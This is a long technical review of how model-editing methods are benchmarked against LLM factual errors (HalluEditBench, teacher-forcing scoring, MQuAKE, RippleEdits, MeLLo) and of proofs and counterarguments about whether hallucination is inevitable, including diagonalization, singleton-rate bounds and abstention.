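Huang and colleagues started their own benchmark, HalluEditBench, with 143,557 fact triples on 26 topics from Wikidata, a public database. They dropped triples whose question has several right answers, such as which country Canada has diplomatic relations with. They turned the rest into questions and kept the ones a model got wrong. This gave 12,619 errors for Llama 2 7B, 13,210 for Llama 3 8B and 14,366 for Mistral 7B, from which they sampled about 2,000 per model. Efficacy before editing is therefore 0%.

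FT-M corrected only about 60% of these verified errors in Llama 2 and Mistral, and MEMIT's score fell similarly. From worst to best, the seven methods usually ranked as follows: constrained fine-tuning, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA (which trains small added matrices), in-context editing and GRACE. The last two leave the original weights unchanged. In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt, and GRACE stores corrections in a separate lookup table attached to one layer.

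Questions the model already answered correctly can't explain the whole fall. On WikiData-recent, ROME raised the score by 50.0 points though only 52.6% of the answers had been wrong before the edit, so it corrected at least 95% of the wrong ones. FT-M corrected all of them. Either the new errors were much harder to correct, or the older tests used scoring that was too lenient.

### How the older tests marked answers

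Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that the scoring method explained most of the gap between edits' reported success and their performance in ordinary question answering. They assembled 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering sets, including SimpleQA, and made a separate edit for each question a model had got wrong. Across three models and six methods, average efficacy was 95.6% under the scoring usual in editing research, but 38.9% when the same edits were scored as in a question-answering test. Under the question-answering scoring, FT-M reached 61.1% on Llama 2 7B, ROME 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

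Edits are usually scored with teacher forcing, in which the test software feeds the model each token of the right answer in turn, regardless of what the model produced. Suppose the right answer, "Jakub Pachocki", splits into four tokens, and the edited model would begin its answer with "Ilya". The software marks that token wrong but then supplies the first token of "Jakub", after which the model may well produce the remaining three. If it does, it scores 75%, although a user would have read "Ilya Sutskever".

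The software also cuts each answer off at the length of the correct answer, which hides any faults that come later. One edited model, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another correctly gave April 1st as the date of April Fools' Day but added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions, changing one part of the marking at a time. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

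| Marking | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 99.8% |
| The prompt includes task instructions | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 41.2% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 3.6% |
| A second model judges the answer, with no credit for partial matches | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 0.3% |
| The edited model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 0.0% |

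Teacher forcing accounted for about eight points of the drop in ROME's score. Letting the model finish its answer accounted for 23, more than the other three changes together, though the size of each step depends partly on the order in which the changes are made. Some of the answers that failed at this last step do contain the right name. An answer that repeats "Röntgen" six times still tells the reader who won the prize. The 55.6% figure therefore understates how often the edit replaced the fact, but it is a fair estimate of how often the model gives an acceptable reply.

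The two benchmarks give similar results for FT-M on Llama 2 but opposite results for GRACE, which had the best efficacy in HalluEditBench but corrected 1.2% of Llama 2's errors in Yang and colleagues' test. HalluEditBench measures efficacy with the same question used to make the edit, which suits GRACE because it looks up stored questions. Task instructions make the input differ from the stored question, and GRACE's score more than halved when Yang and colleagues added them. They attribute most of GRACE's failure to false text that followed the right answer.

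Repeated editing made the results far worse. After 1,000 edits made one at a time with ROME or MEMIT, none of the three models answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. The ROME edits used the corrected code, which had scored 97.9% on a more lenient test after 5,000 edits to GPT-J. With FT-M, the models answered 23% to 53% of the edited questions correctly, but Llama 3 then answered only 0.4% of unrelated questions correctly.

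Yang and colleagues describe their work as proof that the evaluation problems exist, not as a survey of every method. They tested only methods that change or add parameters, so their results don't show how well putting the new fact in the prompt works.

### Rephrased questions, unrelated facts and objections

Generalization scores in HalluEditBench were above zero even before editing, because a model that got the original question wrong sometimes got another version right. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. A model that guesses would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, a quarter of the multiple-choice ones, and almost none of the rephrased and reversed ones, averaging about 25%. A generalization score therefore means little without the unedited model's score for comparison.

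By that comparison, only in-context editing clearly improved generalization. The other methods raised it slightly or lowered it, and GRACE lowered it on every type of question. A system using GRACE could correct its answer to the exact question in an engineer's report, then do worse than before when a customer reworded that question.

The edits also had poor locality, meaning that they often changed answers to unrelated questions. On Llama 3 and Mistral, every method except FT-M and in-context editing preserved fewer than 40% of these answers. FT-M preserved about 80% on Mistral, and in-context editing preserved about 60% on Llama 3. Results also varied by subject. On Llama 3, in-context editing preserved nearly 80% of answers about places but only about 50% of those about art.

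Yang and colleagues, in contrast, found only minor side effects from single edits, probably because they asked different questions. After an edit about whom the photographer Grete Stern married, they asked when a clock tower in London was built, whereas Huang and colleagues asked about another property of the edited subject. Asking both kinds of question helps, as does recording whether each answer was right, because HalluEditBench's locality score counts any changed answer as damage, even if it changed from false to true.

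When the software sent objections to an edited answer, Llama 2 soon stopped confirming it, whichever editing method was used. On Llama 3 and Mistral, scores for ROME and MEMIT stayed fairly high and almost constant through ten objections, while in-context editing and GRACE scored badly. But the right reply to the objection is always "yes", so a model that tends to answer "yes" to any yes-or-no question would also score well. Repeating the test with Sutskever's name, where the right reply is "no", would show whether a model had kept the edit or just tended to agree.

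It is also unclear how firmly a model should keep to its answer when a user disputes it. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that developers want a model to accept every correction from them but to resist false claims from users. If OpenAI appoints another chief scientist after the edit, the answer "Jakub Pachocki" will be out of date, and a user who objects to it will be right.

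### Following the consequences

HalluEditBench's portability results look damaging for editing. Accuracy was much lower on questions that take two or more steps than on the edited question, and most methods left the model less accurate on these multi-step questions than it was before editing. In-context editing improved accuracy on them only slightly at best. Huang and colleagues conclude that edited models may not reason with the new fact at all.

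Some of the test questions have right answers that don't depend on the edit. Llama 3 8B gave Fiat's founder as someone called Vincenzo, and the edit changed the name to Giovanni Agnelli. The two-step question asks for the founder's nationality, and the three-step question asks for the capital of his country. A model could answer "Italian" and "Rome" by associating Fiat with Italy, whichever founder it names. Such questions can reveal damage from the edit, but not whether the model uses the new fact. The chief-scientist question is a better test because the edit should change the answer from Russia to Poland.

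*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes only edits that change the final answer. One example changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, then asks who is married to the prime minister. Zhong, Wu and colleagues drew chains of two to four facts from Wikidata and used only those in which GPT-J could recall every unedited fact. The table shows results on 3,000 chains with invented changes. For the last column, they prompted the model to write out its steps.

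| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Chained questions right | Right with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The 40.5% score was graded against the old answers and the later scores against the new ones, so a model that ignored the edit would also score close to zero. The fall to about 7% therefore doesn't show that GPT-J lost the ability to answer the questions. The unedited score is a realistic ceiling, because GPT-J could recall every fact in these chains and still combined them correctly only two times in five.

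The results were similar for facts that really changed between 2021 and 2023. On 1,868 chains based on such facts, ROME inserted every new fact, but GPT-J used it correctly in 0.3% of the chained questions, or 11.3% when it wrote out its steps. This may be because the model has to do the lookups in order. To find the chief scientist's birthplace, it must retrieve "Pachocki" and then look up his birthplace, but by then the computation may have passed the layers that would do the second lookup. If the model writes the name down first, the second lookup starts again from the bottom layer.

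The scoring rule inflates all these figures, since Zhong and colleagues count a chain as correct if the model answers any one of three wordings of its question correctly. If each wording has an independent 20% chance of success, the model gets 20% of questions right but 49% of chains (1 − 0.8³). *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) therefore reports accuracy per question as well as per chain.

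A right answer can also come from wrong steps. If the model misidentifies OpenAI's chief scientist as Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who was also born in Poland, it will still answer "Poland". *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore accepts an answer only if every intermediate answer is right, which requires a method that writes them out. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) instead asks for the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined answer separately. If the model names Pachocki and gives his birthplace correctly but still answers "Russia", it has failed to combine the two facts. The paper also tests edited facts in the first and second steps separately, with 240 and 359 questions respectively.

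Chained questions cover only some of the facts that an edit should change or leave alone. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits with six kinds of test. Applied to OpenAI, they would work like this:

- **Logical generalization:** Pachocki's own post is now chief scientist of OpenAI.
- **Compositionality I:** The country where OpenAI's chief scientist was born is now Poland.
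- **Compositionality II:** The chief scientist of the company that makes ChatGPT is now Pachocki.
- **Subject aliasing:** The new answer also appears when the question uses another name for OpenAI.
- **Preservation:** If an edit adds one person to a list, such as OpenAI's founders, the others stay on it.
- **Relation specificity:** The chief executive is still Sam Altman.

To separate failed propagation from missing knowledge, Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and related facts the model already knew. Even so, methods that change weights averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. Accuracy on aliases was at least 87% in every setting. But on GPT-2 XL, ROME scored only 27% on logical generalization and about 38% on relation specificity and both kinds of composition.

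Edits to well-known subjects had more consequences that the model could get wrong. ROME's logical generalization on GPT-J was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. This matters because the outdated facts that users notice first are often about famous people and companies.

Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failures of ROME on the first LLaMA model. In 20.5% of them, the model gave the same answer as before the edit. In 45%, it abstained, with phrases such as "a mystery", and in 34.5% it produced a wrong answer or unrelated text. The abstentions are a loss of knowledge but not hallucinations. Some of the 34.5% are false answers to questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

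Newer methods have improved some of these scores. *SUIT* (2025) ran RippleEdits on 100 single edits to popular subjects:

| Method | Logical | Composition I | Composition II | Aliases | Preservation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 18.8% | 25.6% | 0% | 13.1% | 7.4% | 22.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 21.0% | 48.2% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 59.7% |
| SUIT | 25.7% | 49.7% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |

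AlphaEdit and SUIT preserve related knowledge much better than MEMIT, but all three methods failed every test of the second kind of composition. After such an edit, a model might name Pachocki when asked about OpenAI but Sutskever when asked about the maker of ChatGPT. MEMIT scored 13.1% on aliases, far below the 87% minimum in the original study, so the set-ups must differ considerably. The sample of 100 edits is also small.

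### Keeping corrections outside the weights

In-context editing did better than weight changes on most of these tests. Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. Averaged over the three parts of RippleEdits, this method beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. It doesn't require access to the weights, so they could also use it on GPT-3, a closed model, where it scored between 78% and 90%.

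The comparison isn't quite even, because the test software gives the model the right correction with every question. The model can then answer "Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI?" by reading the prompt, provided it follows a conflict policy that puts the prompt above what it learned in training. In actual use, the system has to work out which correction each question needs. Including all the corrections soon becomes impractical, since 12,000 corrections of 20 tokens each would add 240,000 tokens to every prompt.

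Zhong and colleagues built a system called MeLLo that chooses the correction. It stores each new fact as a sentence in an external memory and then answers a chained question in steps:

1. The model writes the first simpler question, such as "Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI?"
2. It gives a tentative answer from its weights, here "Ilya Sutskever".
3. A search program finds the most similar sentence in the memory.
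4. The model checks whether that sentence contradicts its answer. If it does, the model adopts the stored fact, and otherwise it keeps its own answer.
5. It writes the next question, "Where was Jakub Pachocki born?", or gives the final answer.

Using GPT-J with the edits for one chain at a time, MeLLo answered 38.9% of the questions about invented changes correctly, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT. With the edits for all 3,000 chains at once, MeLLo's accuracy fell to 14.2% and MEMIT's to 5.4%. MeLLo was more accurate with GPT-3.5, where its accuracy fell from 52.1% to 30.9%. On questions about real changes, its accuracy with GPT-3.5 fell only from 91.1% to 85.5%.

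MeLLo can fail at every step. If the search finds the right sentence 90% of the time, a question that needs three edited facts gets all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). But an operator can read the memory and delete an outdated entry without changing the model's weights. Undoing one edit among thousands in a weight matrix is much harder.

### Which other beliefs should change

Often nobody knows what should follow from an edit, though all these benchmarks assume that somebody does. In Hase and colleagues' example, someone learns from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The new fact doesn't determine whether both are American, both Canadian, or both citizens of a third country. If a model is edited to include this fact, there is no agreed probability that it should then give to "Obama is American".

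Philosophers have studied how a reasoner should revise its beliefs for decades, in a field called belief revision. In the classical theory, a reasoner whose beliefs contradict each other should give up those that explain and inform the least, but there is no generally accepted standard for choosing them. Two people with different background beliefs can also rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An evaluator would therefore need to know what else a model "believed" before an edit to judge whether it responded sensibly, and editing tests don't examine this.

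The chief-scientist edit has the same gaps. The triple (OpenAI, chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki) doesn't specify whether Sutskever left the company or moved to another post, or who took over Pachocki's old job. It also has no date, so it doesn't show who was chief scientist in 2023. A news article would include some of this information, but ROME receives only the prompt and the new name.

Hase and colleagues therefore built a small artificial world in which the right consequences can be calculated. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on simple sentences about people and things from Wikidata, and arranged for some facts to make others more likely. A person's education, for instance, affects their probable occupation. A statistical model fitted to the same sentences served as the ideal reasoner. It calculates the probability of an occupation by adding up, over all schools,

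P(occupation given school) × P(school).

Suppose 60% of the people who went to school A are architects, compared with 10% from school B. If a reasoner assigns a 95% probability to someone having gone to A and 5% to B, the probability that she is an architect is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%. If an edit swaps the probabilities of the two schools, the probability that she is an architect should fall to 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 12.5%. It shouldn't fall to zero, because some people from B are architects too.

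The edited model learned every new statement it was given. But when an edit should also have changed the most likely answer about a second property of the same subject, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. In one case, an edit changed the university a woman had attended, which should have changed her most likely occupation from film producer to politician. The model gave the new university but not the new occupation. It also failed to accept a sentence stating that the new statement was true.

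These results come from a single editing method on a very small model, which handled "and", "or" and "not" badly even before editing. Hase and colleagues say that a larger model might do better. They also doubt that failures like these always count against the editing method. A model trained on text by millions of authors may imitate many people's beliefs without consistently holding any itself, in which case an edit has no single set of beliefs to revise.

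They nevertheless defend research on editing, because developers need some way to control what a model treats as true. They contrast their position with that of Pinter and Elhadad, who argued in 2023 that language models are too unreliable to serve as editable stores of knowledge. Pinter and Elhadad recommended alternatives such as updating documents that a model can search. The test results support their advice for facts that change often, but don't rule out a better editing method.

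### Finding the errors first

Every test in this section requires someone to first compile a list of the model's errors and the correct answers. One automated pass over 26 topics found 12,619 errors in Llama 2 7B. Even if edits succeeded at FT-M's rate and didn't interfere with each other, about 5,000 of those errors would remain.

The 12,619 errors can't be converted into an error rate, because Huang and colleagues removed an unstated number of the 143,557 original triples before asking any questions. Dividing by all 143,557 gives 8.8%, but if 70,000 remained, the model got 18% of the questions wrong, and if 20,000 remained, it got 63% wrong. Yang and colleagues' test has a known total of 19,249 questions. Llama 2 7B failed on 12,715 of them, or 66%, Llama 3 8B on 54% and Mistral 7B on 53%. These rates apply only to those questions, and a different model would need a new list.

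Outdated facts are the easiest errors to list, because the operator can look for events that happened after the training data ended. But when Zhong and colleagues compared copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023, most of the differences were changes in classification. The *Encyclopédie*, for example, had changed from "encyclopedia" to "written work". They had to select by hand six relations, such as head of government, whose changes usually reflected real events.

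Invented answers are much harder to anticipate. DeepSeek-V3 gave three false birthdays for Adam Kalai, and an engineer who knew the right date could insert it. But the model would still lack reliable records of other little-known people's birthdays, and the edit would not teach it to say "I don't know". To correct all such answers in advance, the engineer would need a database of everyone's birthday, and a system that could search that database would have little need for the edits.

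Edits that correct listed errors can also introduce more errors elsewhere than they fix. Suppose users ask 100,000 different questions and a model gets 30,000 wrong. The engineer knows about 12,000 of these errors, and the edits correct 60% of them, or 7,200. If nothing else changes, the hallucination rate falls from 30% to 22.8% of questions. If the edits also spoil 5% of the 70,000 answers that were right, the rate falls only to 26.3%. If they spoil slightly more than 10%, the model ends up worse than before. A test limited to the 12,000 listed errors would give the same 60% in all three cases, so the engineer also needs to mark the model's answers to a random sample of users' questions before and after the edits.

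## Testing the proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Correcting known errors leaves the unknown ones in place. Some theorists claim to have proved the much stronger result that no training method, model design or amount of data could remove all hallucinations. But their proofs define hallucination in different ways, and each leaves open some way to avoid it. Suzuki, He and colleagues note in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that the claim of inevitability has reached journalism and Wikipedia, and that some researchers conclude we must live with hallucinations.

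### A truth function built to defeat every model

Xu and colleagues judge every output against a truth function, which gives the single correct output for each input. A model counts as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong. Since there are infinitely many possible inputs, this definition is very easy to meet.

Their proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

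1. Number all the possible inputs. This can be done because each input is a finite string of characters.
2. Number the models. Each model gets a separate place on the list for every stage of its training, so training it further doesn't take it off the list.
3. For input 1, choose a correct answer that differs from Model 1's output. For input 2, choose one that differs from the outputs of Models 1 and 2, and so on. The answer to input *i* has to differ from the outputs of the first *i* models.

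In the table, four models answer four inputs with whole numbers. The correct answer to each input is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that doesn't appear in bold above it.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **0** | **1** | **0** | **2** |
| Model 2 | 1 | **0** | **0** | **1** |
| Model 3 | 0 | 2 | **1** | **0** |
| Model 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | **3** |
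| Correct answer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Model 3 gets input 2 right, but it gets inputs 3 and 4 wrong and would get every later one wrong too. Each model fails on the input that shares its number and on every input after it. If both lists continue forever, every model makes infinitely many errors.

The proof shows that no single learning method can succeed for every conceivable truth function. But step 3 builds the correct answers out of the models' own outputs, so the proof doesn't show that models must fail on facts about birthdays or court cases. If a program can generate the list of models, another program that isn't on the list can run them, pick the unused number each time and never be wrong.

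Xu and colleagues' main theorems cover lists of models that a program can generate. One such list contains every model whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which they say includes all current models. For other computable models, they build a separate truth function for each, on which that model errs. Suzuki and colleagues strengthen the result with a single truth function on which every computable model errs. No program can compute this function, because that program would itself be a model that never erred on it. It is hard to see how this function relates to the questions people ask a chatbot.

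Real systems also limit the length of their inputs, which makes the number of possible inputs finite. A large enough table could in principle hold the right answer to each, so no model would have to make infinitely many errors.

A simpler way to defeat the proof is to accept abstentions. Suppose "I don't know" counts as an acceptable output for every input, and a fifth model always produces it. Step 3 then fails because the truth function cannot exclude that model's output. The fifth model never hallucinates, but it is useless. Xu and colleagues' theorem still holds under their definition, which normally counts an abstention as an error.

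Questions that nobody can answer don't make hallucination inevitable. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove. A model asked whether the hypothesis is true can reply that those axioms don't settle it. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about decrypting a message without the key, which may take more computation than any system can perform. A model that guesses the message will be wrong, but it can decline to guess.

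### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Even if a model errs on infinitely many inputs, its users may almost never see an error. Suppose that half of all requests are input 1, a quarter are input 2, an eighth are input 3, and so on. The proof guarantees that Model 4 is wrong on every input from 4 onwards and Model 21 on every input from 21 onwards, so both have infinitely many guaranteed errors. These errors affect 12.5% of requests to Model 4, but only about one in a million requests to Model 21.

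Suzuki and colleagues therefore measure the probability of a hallucination, meaning the chance that a model's output for a randomly drawn input is unacceptable. Assuming only that every input has at least one acceptable output, they prove that a single training method can bring the error rate below any target above zero, for any truth function and any distribution of inputs. The method needs enough training examples, and it can fail if the training sample is unlucky, but the chance of that can be made as small as one likes.

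The theorem requires the training examples to be independent draws from the same distribution as the users' inputs, and every example to have an acceptable output. If the developer also knows roughly how long the inputs are, they can calculate in advance how many examples they need. Otherwise, a sufficient number exists, but nobody can say beforehand what it is.

The training method in the proof is rote memorization. The program stores every example and returns the stored output when the same input comes up again. For any other input, it returns an empty reply. With enough examples, the stored inputs cover nearly all the requests.

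The number of examples that this takes is enormous. Let *q* be the share of inputs longer than *n* characters, where *n* is large enough that *q* is less than half the target error rate and less than half the accepted chance of an unlucky sample. Let *A* be the number of different characters raised to the power *n* + 1. (The published formula has the infinite set of all strings in place of the set of characters, but the proof uses the characters.) The sufficient number of examples is

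(A/q) × ln(A/2q).

Suppose the alphabet has 26 letters and a space, 99.6% of questions have at most 20 characters (the length of "Who was Ada Lovelace"), and both targets are 1%. Then *A* is 27²¹, *q* is 0.004, and the formula gives about 2 × 10³⁴ examples. If eight billion people each wrote a million examples a second, they would need more than 80 billion years to write that many.

A better training method wouldn't avoid this in the worst case. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that with too few training examples, every method has an expected error rate of at least 50% for some truth function and some distribution. The threshold for too few again grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. Every method fails because, if the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to any other, a model can only guess on questions that weren't in its training data.

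The general guarantee therefore can't be achieved in practice. Suzuki and colleagues say their figures don't show how much data real models need, because language has regularities that the theorem doesn't account for. For example, a model that has learned to add doesn't need to memorize every sum. Their theorem is a good reply to the diagonal argument, but it doesn't estimate how low a real model's error rate can go.

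The memorizing program needs so much data only because it has to answer nearly every question. If it replied "I don't know" to unfamiliar inputs, and evaluators accepted that, it would never hallucinate, even if it had memorized only ten examples.

Suzuki and colleagues concede that whether a tiny error rate is acceptable depends on the use. They compare such errors to those in data compression, where engineers accept a very small chance of losing a message. A chatbot that answered a billion questions a day with an error rate of one in a million would still give 1,000 false answers daily.

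### Generating valid text and recognizing it

The diagonal argument gives no error rate and doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays but spelled its words correctly. A statistical argument does better on both points. Kalai and Vempala first made it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and Kalai and colleagues later extended it to prompts and abstentions.

In the proof, V is the set of valid strings and E is the set of plausible errors. A model's error rate is the total probability it gives to strings in E. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, in order to show that a model will produce falsehoods even if it never trained on any.

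The proof compares writing text with a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given string is valid. Half the strings in this test come from the training distribution and are valid, and the other half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a string if the probability it gives to that string is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is

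error rate ≥ 2 × (share of strings misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted strings and their share of the training distribution. It measures a special, rather weak form of calibration, based on how closely the model's output matches the training text.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately:

- **False strings that the judge accepts.** The model produces each of them with a probability above 1/|E|, but each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. They therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the share misjudged.
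- **Valid strings that the judge rejects.** The model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|. If δ is small, the rejected strings as a group must have about the same total probability in the model as in the training text. The valid ones can take only a little of it, so the rest goes to false strings.

The theorem's bound is nearly exact for a birthday that never appears in the training text. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It therefore misjudges the valid half of the test and none of the other half, a misjudgment rate of 50%. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.73%.

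A model that always abstains makes no errors, and this doesn't contradict the guarantee. The model gives a probability of 100% to a reply that the training text never contains for this person, so δ is 100 percentage points and the guaranteed minimum falls below zero.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Suppose the accepted strings make up 70% of the training text but the model gives them a total probability of only 60%. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the cross-entropy loss, so training will push the model to raise them until the two totals match. This argument applies to any model flexible enough to make that adjustment, whether or not it is a transformer.

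### The singleton rate in numbers

For facts that follow no pattern, the theorem leads to a simple estimate of the error rate. Kalai and colleagues call a prompt a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples.

If ten sentences about birthdays include four about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about three other people, the last three people are singletons. The singleton rate is 30%, because the three singletons are divided by the ten sentences rather than the five people.

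This rate also estimates how often the next sentence will be about somebody new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. We can see why by removing one of the ten sentences at random. The chance that its subject doesn't appear in the other nine is exactly 30%.

When a person's birthday isn't in the training data, nothing in training can favor the right date, so the proof can treat the date as if it were drawn after training ends. On average, the judge will misjudge half the test strings about such people. Doubling the error rate from these strings gives the share of prompts about such people, which is approximately the singleton rate.

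The formal theorem assumes that each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that abstaining is also valid. With *s* for the singleton rate, *N* for the number of training examples and *W* for the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, there is a probability of at least 99% that

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays, *W* is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, a million examples and perfect calibration, the second term is 0.5% and the third is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or 11.8%. The theorem therefore guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7%. The supplement to the *Nature* article also describes a calibrated model that does almost as well as the theorem allows. It memorizes every answer it has seen. For unfamiliar people, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a random date.

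| Training examples | Error rate guaranteed by the theorem | Upper limit for the memorizing model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | None | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The guarantee is low for a million examples because the proof has to allow for chance variation, which matters more in a small sample. It doesn't mean that models hallucinate less when they have less data. Kalai and colleagues' informal version, that a 20% singleton rate means an error rate of at least 20%, is close to the theorem only when the training set is very large.

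The guaranteed error rate applies when prompts occur as often in use as they do in the training data. Users who mostly ask about Einstein will see far fewer errors, and those who mostly ask about obscure people will see more. Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can be applied separately to each kind of fact, so the same model may have a high minimum error rate for birthdays and none for capital cities, which appear many times in any large body of text.

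The bound does not explain errors on facts that follow a pattern, such as sums, or that the training text repeats. Chatbots still invent many references to books and articles, although authors, libraries and journals tend to list real ones in several places. The *Nature* version suggests that these errors come from how a neural network represents titles, since a database filled from the same text would be more reliable.

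A poor representation of text can cause errors however much data a model is trained on. For example, a trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from only the two words before it. The phrases "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after each. If the two prompts are equally common, and the only correct endings are "her mind" for the first and "his mind" for the second, the model will be wrong at least half the time. A transformer avoids this error because attention can bring in information from the first word.

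### Why only base models have to hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system with a database and a calculator that never hallucinates. The database answers a fixed set of questions, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", the calculator handles well-formed sums like 3 + 8, and the system outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

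This counterexample works because the bound applies only when the model's output matches the training text. Post-training can make an assistant abstain more often than the people who wrote that text. Its δ will then be large, and the theorem no longer implies that it must make errors. Kalai and colleagues say that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be expected to be poorly calibrated.

"Calibrated" can mean that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, or that its output matches the training text. A model needs the first kind of calibration to know when to abstain. For example, an assistant might correctly estimate that its best guess at Kalai's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, and abstain for that reason. Its replies would then not be calibrated in the second sense, because a sentence about someone's birthday in the training text usually gives a date.

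The database system lacks nearly all the usefulness of a chatbot. Suppose it can answer 50 of 1,000 user questions and abstains on the rest, while an ordinary assistant answers 600 correctly and 250 wrongly, and abstains on 150. If correct answers earn one point, the database system scores higher only when each wrong answer loses more than 2.2 points, because 600 − 250 × 2.2 = 50. That penalty corresponds to a confidence target of 69%. For most everyday questions people would prefer the assistant, but a system that controls drug doses might need a much higher target.

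Someone also has to keep the entries up to date, or the system will give answers that are no longer true. Software that matched rephrased questions to the entries would make the system more useful, but could sometimes retrieve the answer to a different question.

The example therefore refutes the claim that every possible system must hallucinate. It doesn't show that a system can answer as many questions as a current chatbot without hallucinating. OpenAI's companion post says that hallucinations aren't inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain", but abstaining helps users only if the model does it on most of the questions it would get wrong and few of those it would get right. Developers who rank models by accuracy also discourage abstaining.

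### Avoiding errors or covering the whole language

Another group of proofs concerns a model that must produce the full variety of valid text. In a framework that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024, an algorithm receives more and more strings from an unknown language and must produce new strings that belong to it. A "language" here is any set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements in a fixed format. The algorithm is given a collection of candidate languages that includes the right one, but not which one it is. It succeeds if, after a finite number of errors, it produces only valid strings.

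According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), this is possible for every countable collection of languages, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But the algorithm may succeed by producing only a small part of the language. Suppose the strings so far are 4, 8 and 12, and the language could be all whole numbers, all even numbers or all multiples of 4. The number 16 is safe because it belongs to all three. An algorithm that kept to multiples of 4 would never make an error, but if the language were all whole numbers, it would miss three-quarters of them. An algorithm that also tried 6 would cover more of either larger language, but would make an error if the language were the multiples of 4.

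In this small example, more strings would eventually settle the question. Kalai and colleagues summarize the results of Kleinberg and Mullainathan and of Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) for harder cases. For broad classes of languages, any model that generalizes beyond its training data either produces invalid strings or fails to produce the full range of valid ones (mode collapse).

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* relaxes the rule that the number of errors must be finite, letting an algorithm make errors forever as long as they stay below a given share of its output. This makes generation possible for some uncountable collections that the original rule excluded, and raising the permitted rate adds still more. Greater variety can therefore require tolerating some errors.

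A question-answering assistant can avoid much of this trade-off because it doesn't need to produce every valid string. If a user asks for the capital of France, one correct sentence is enough. The database-and-calculator system is an extreme case, with no invalid output and almost no variety. The trade-off matters more when someone wants variety, such as when a scientist asks for many new hypotheses.

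### Experiments on the singleton bound

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether models hallucinate more when more of their training facts are singletons. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The training data consisted of 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They raised or lowered the singleton rate by changing how often facts were repeated, then counted how many of 10,000 generated statements were false.

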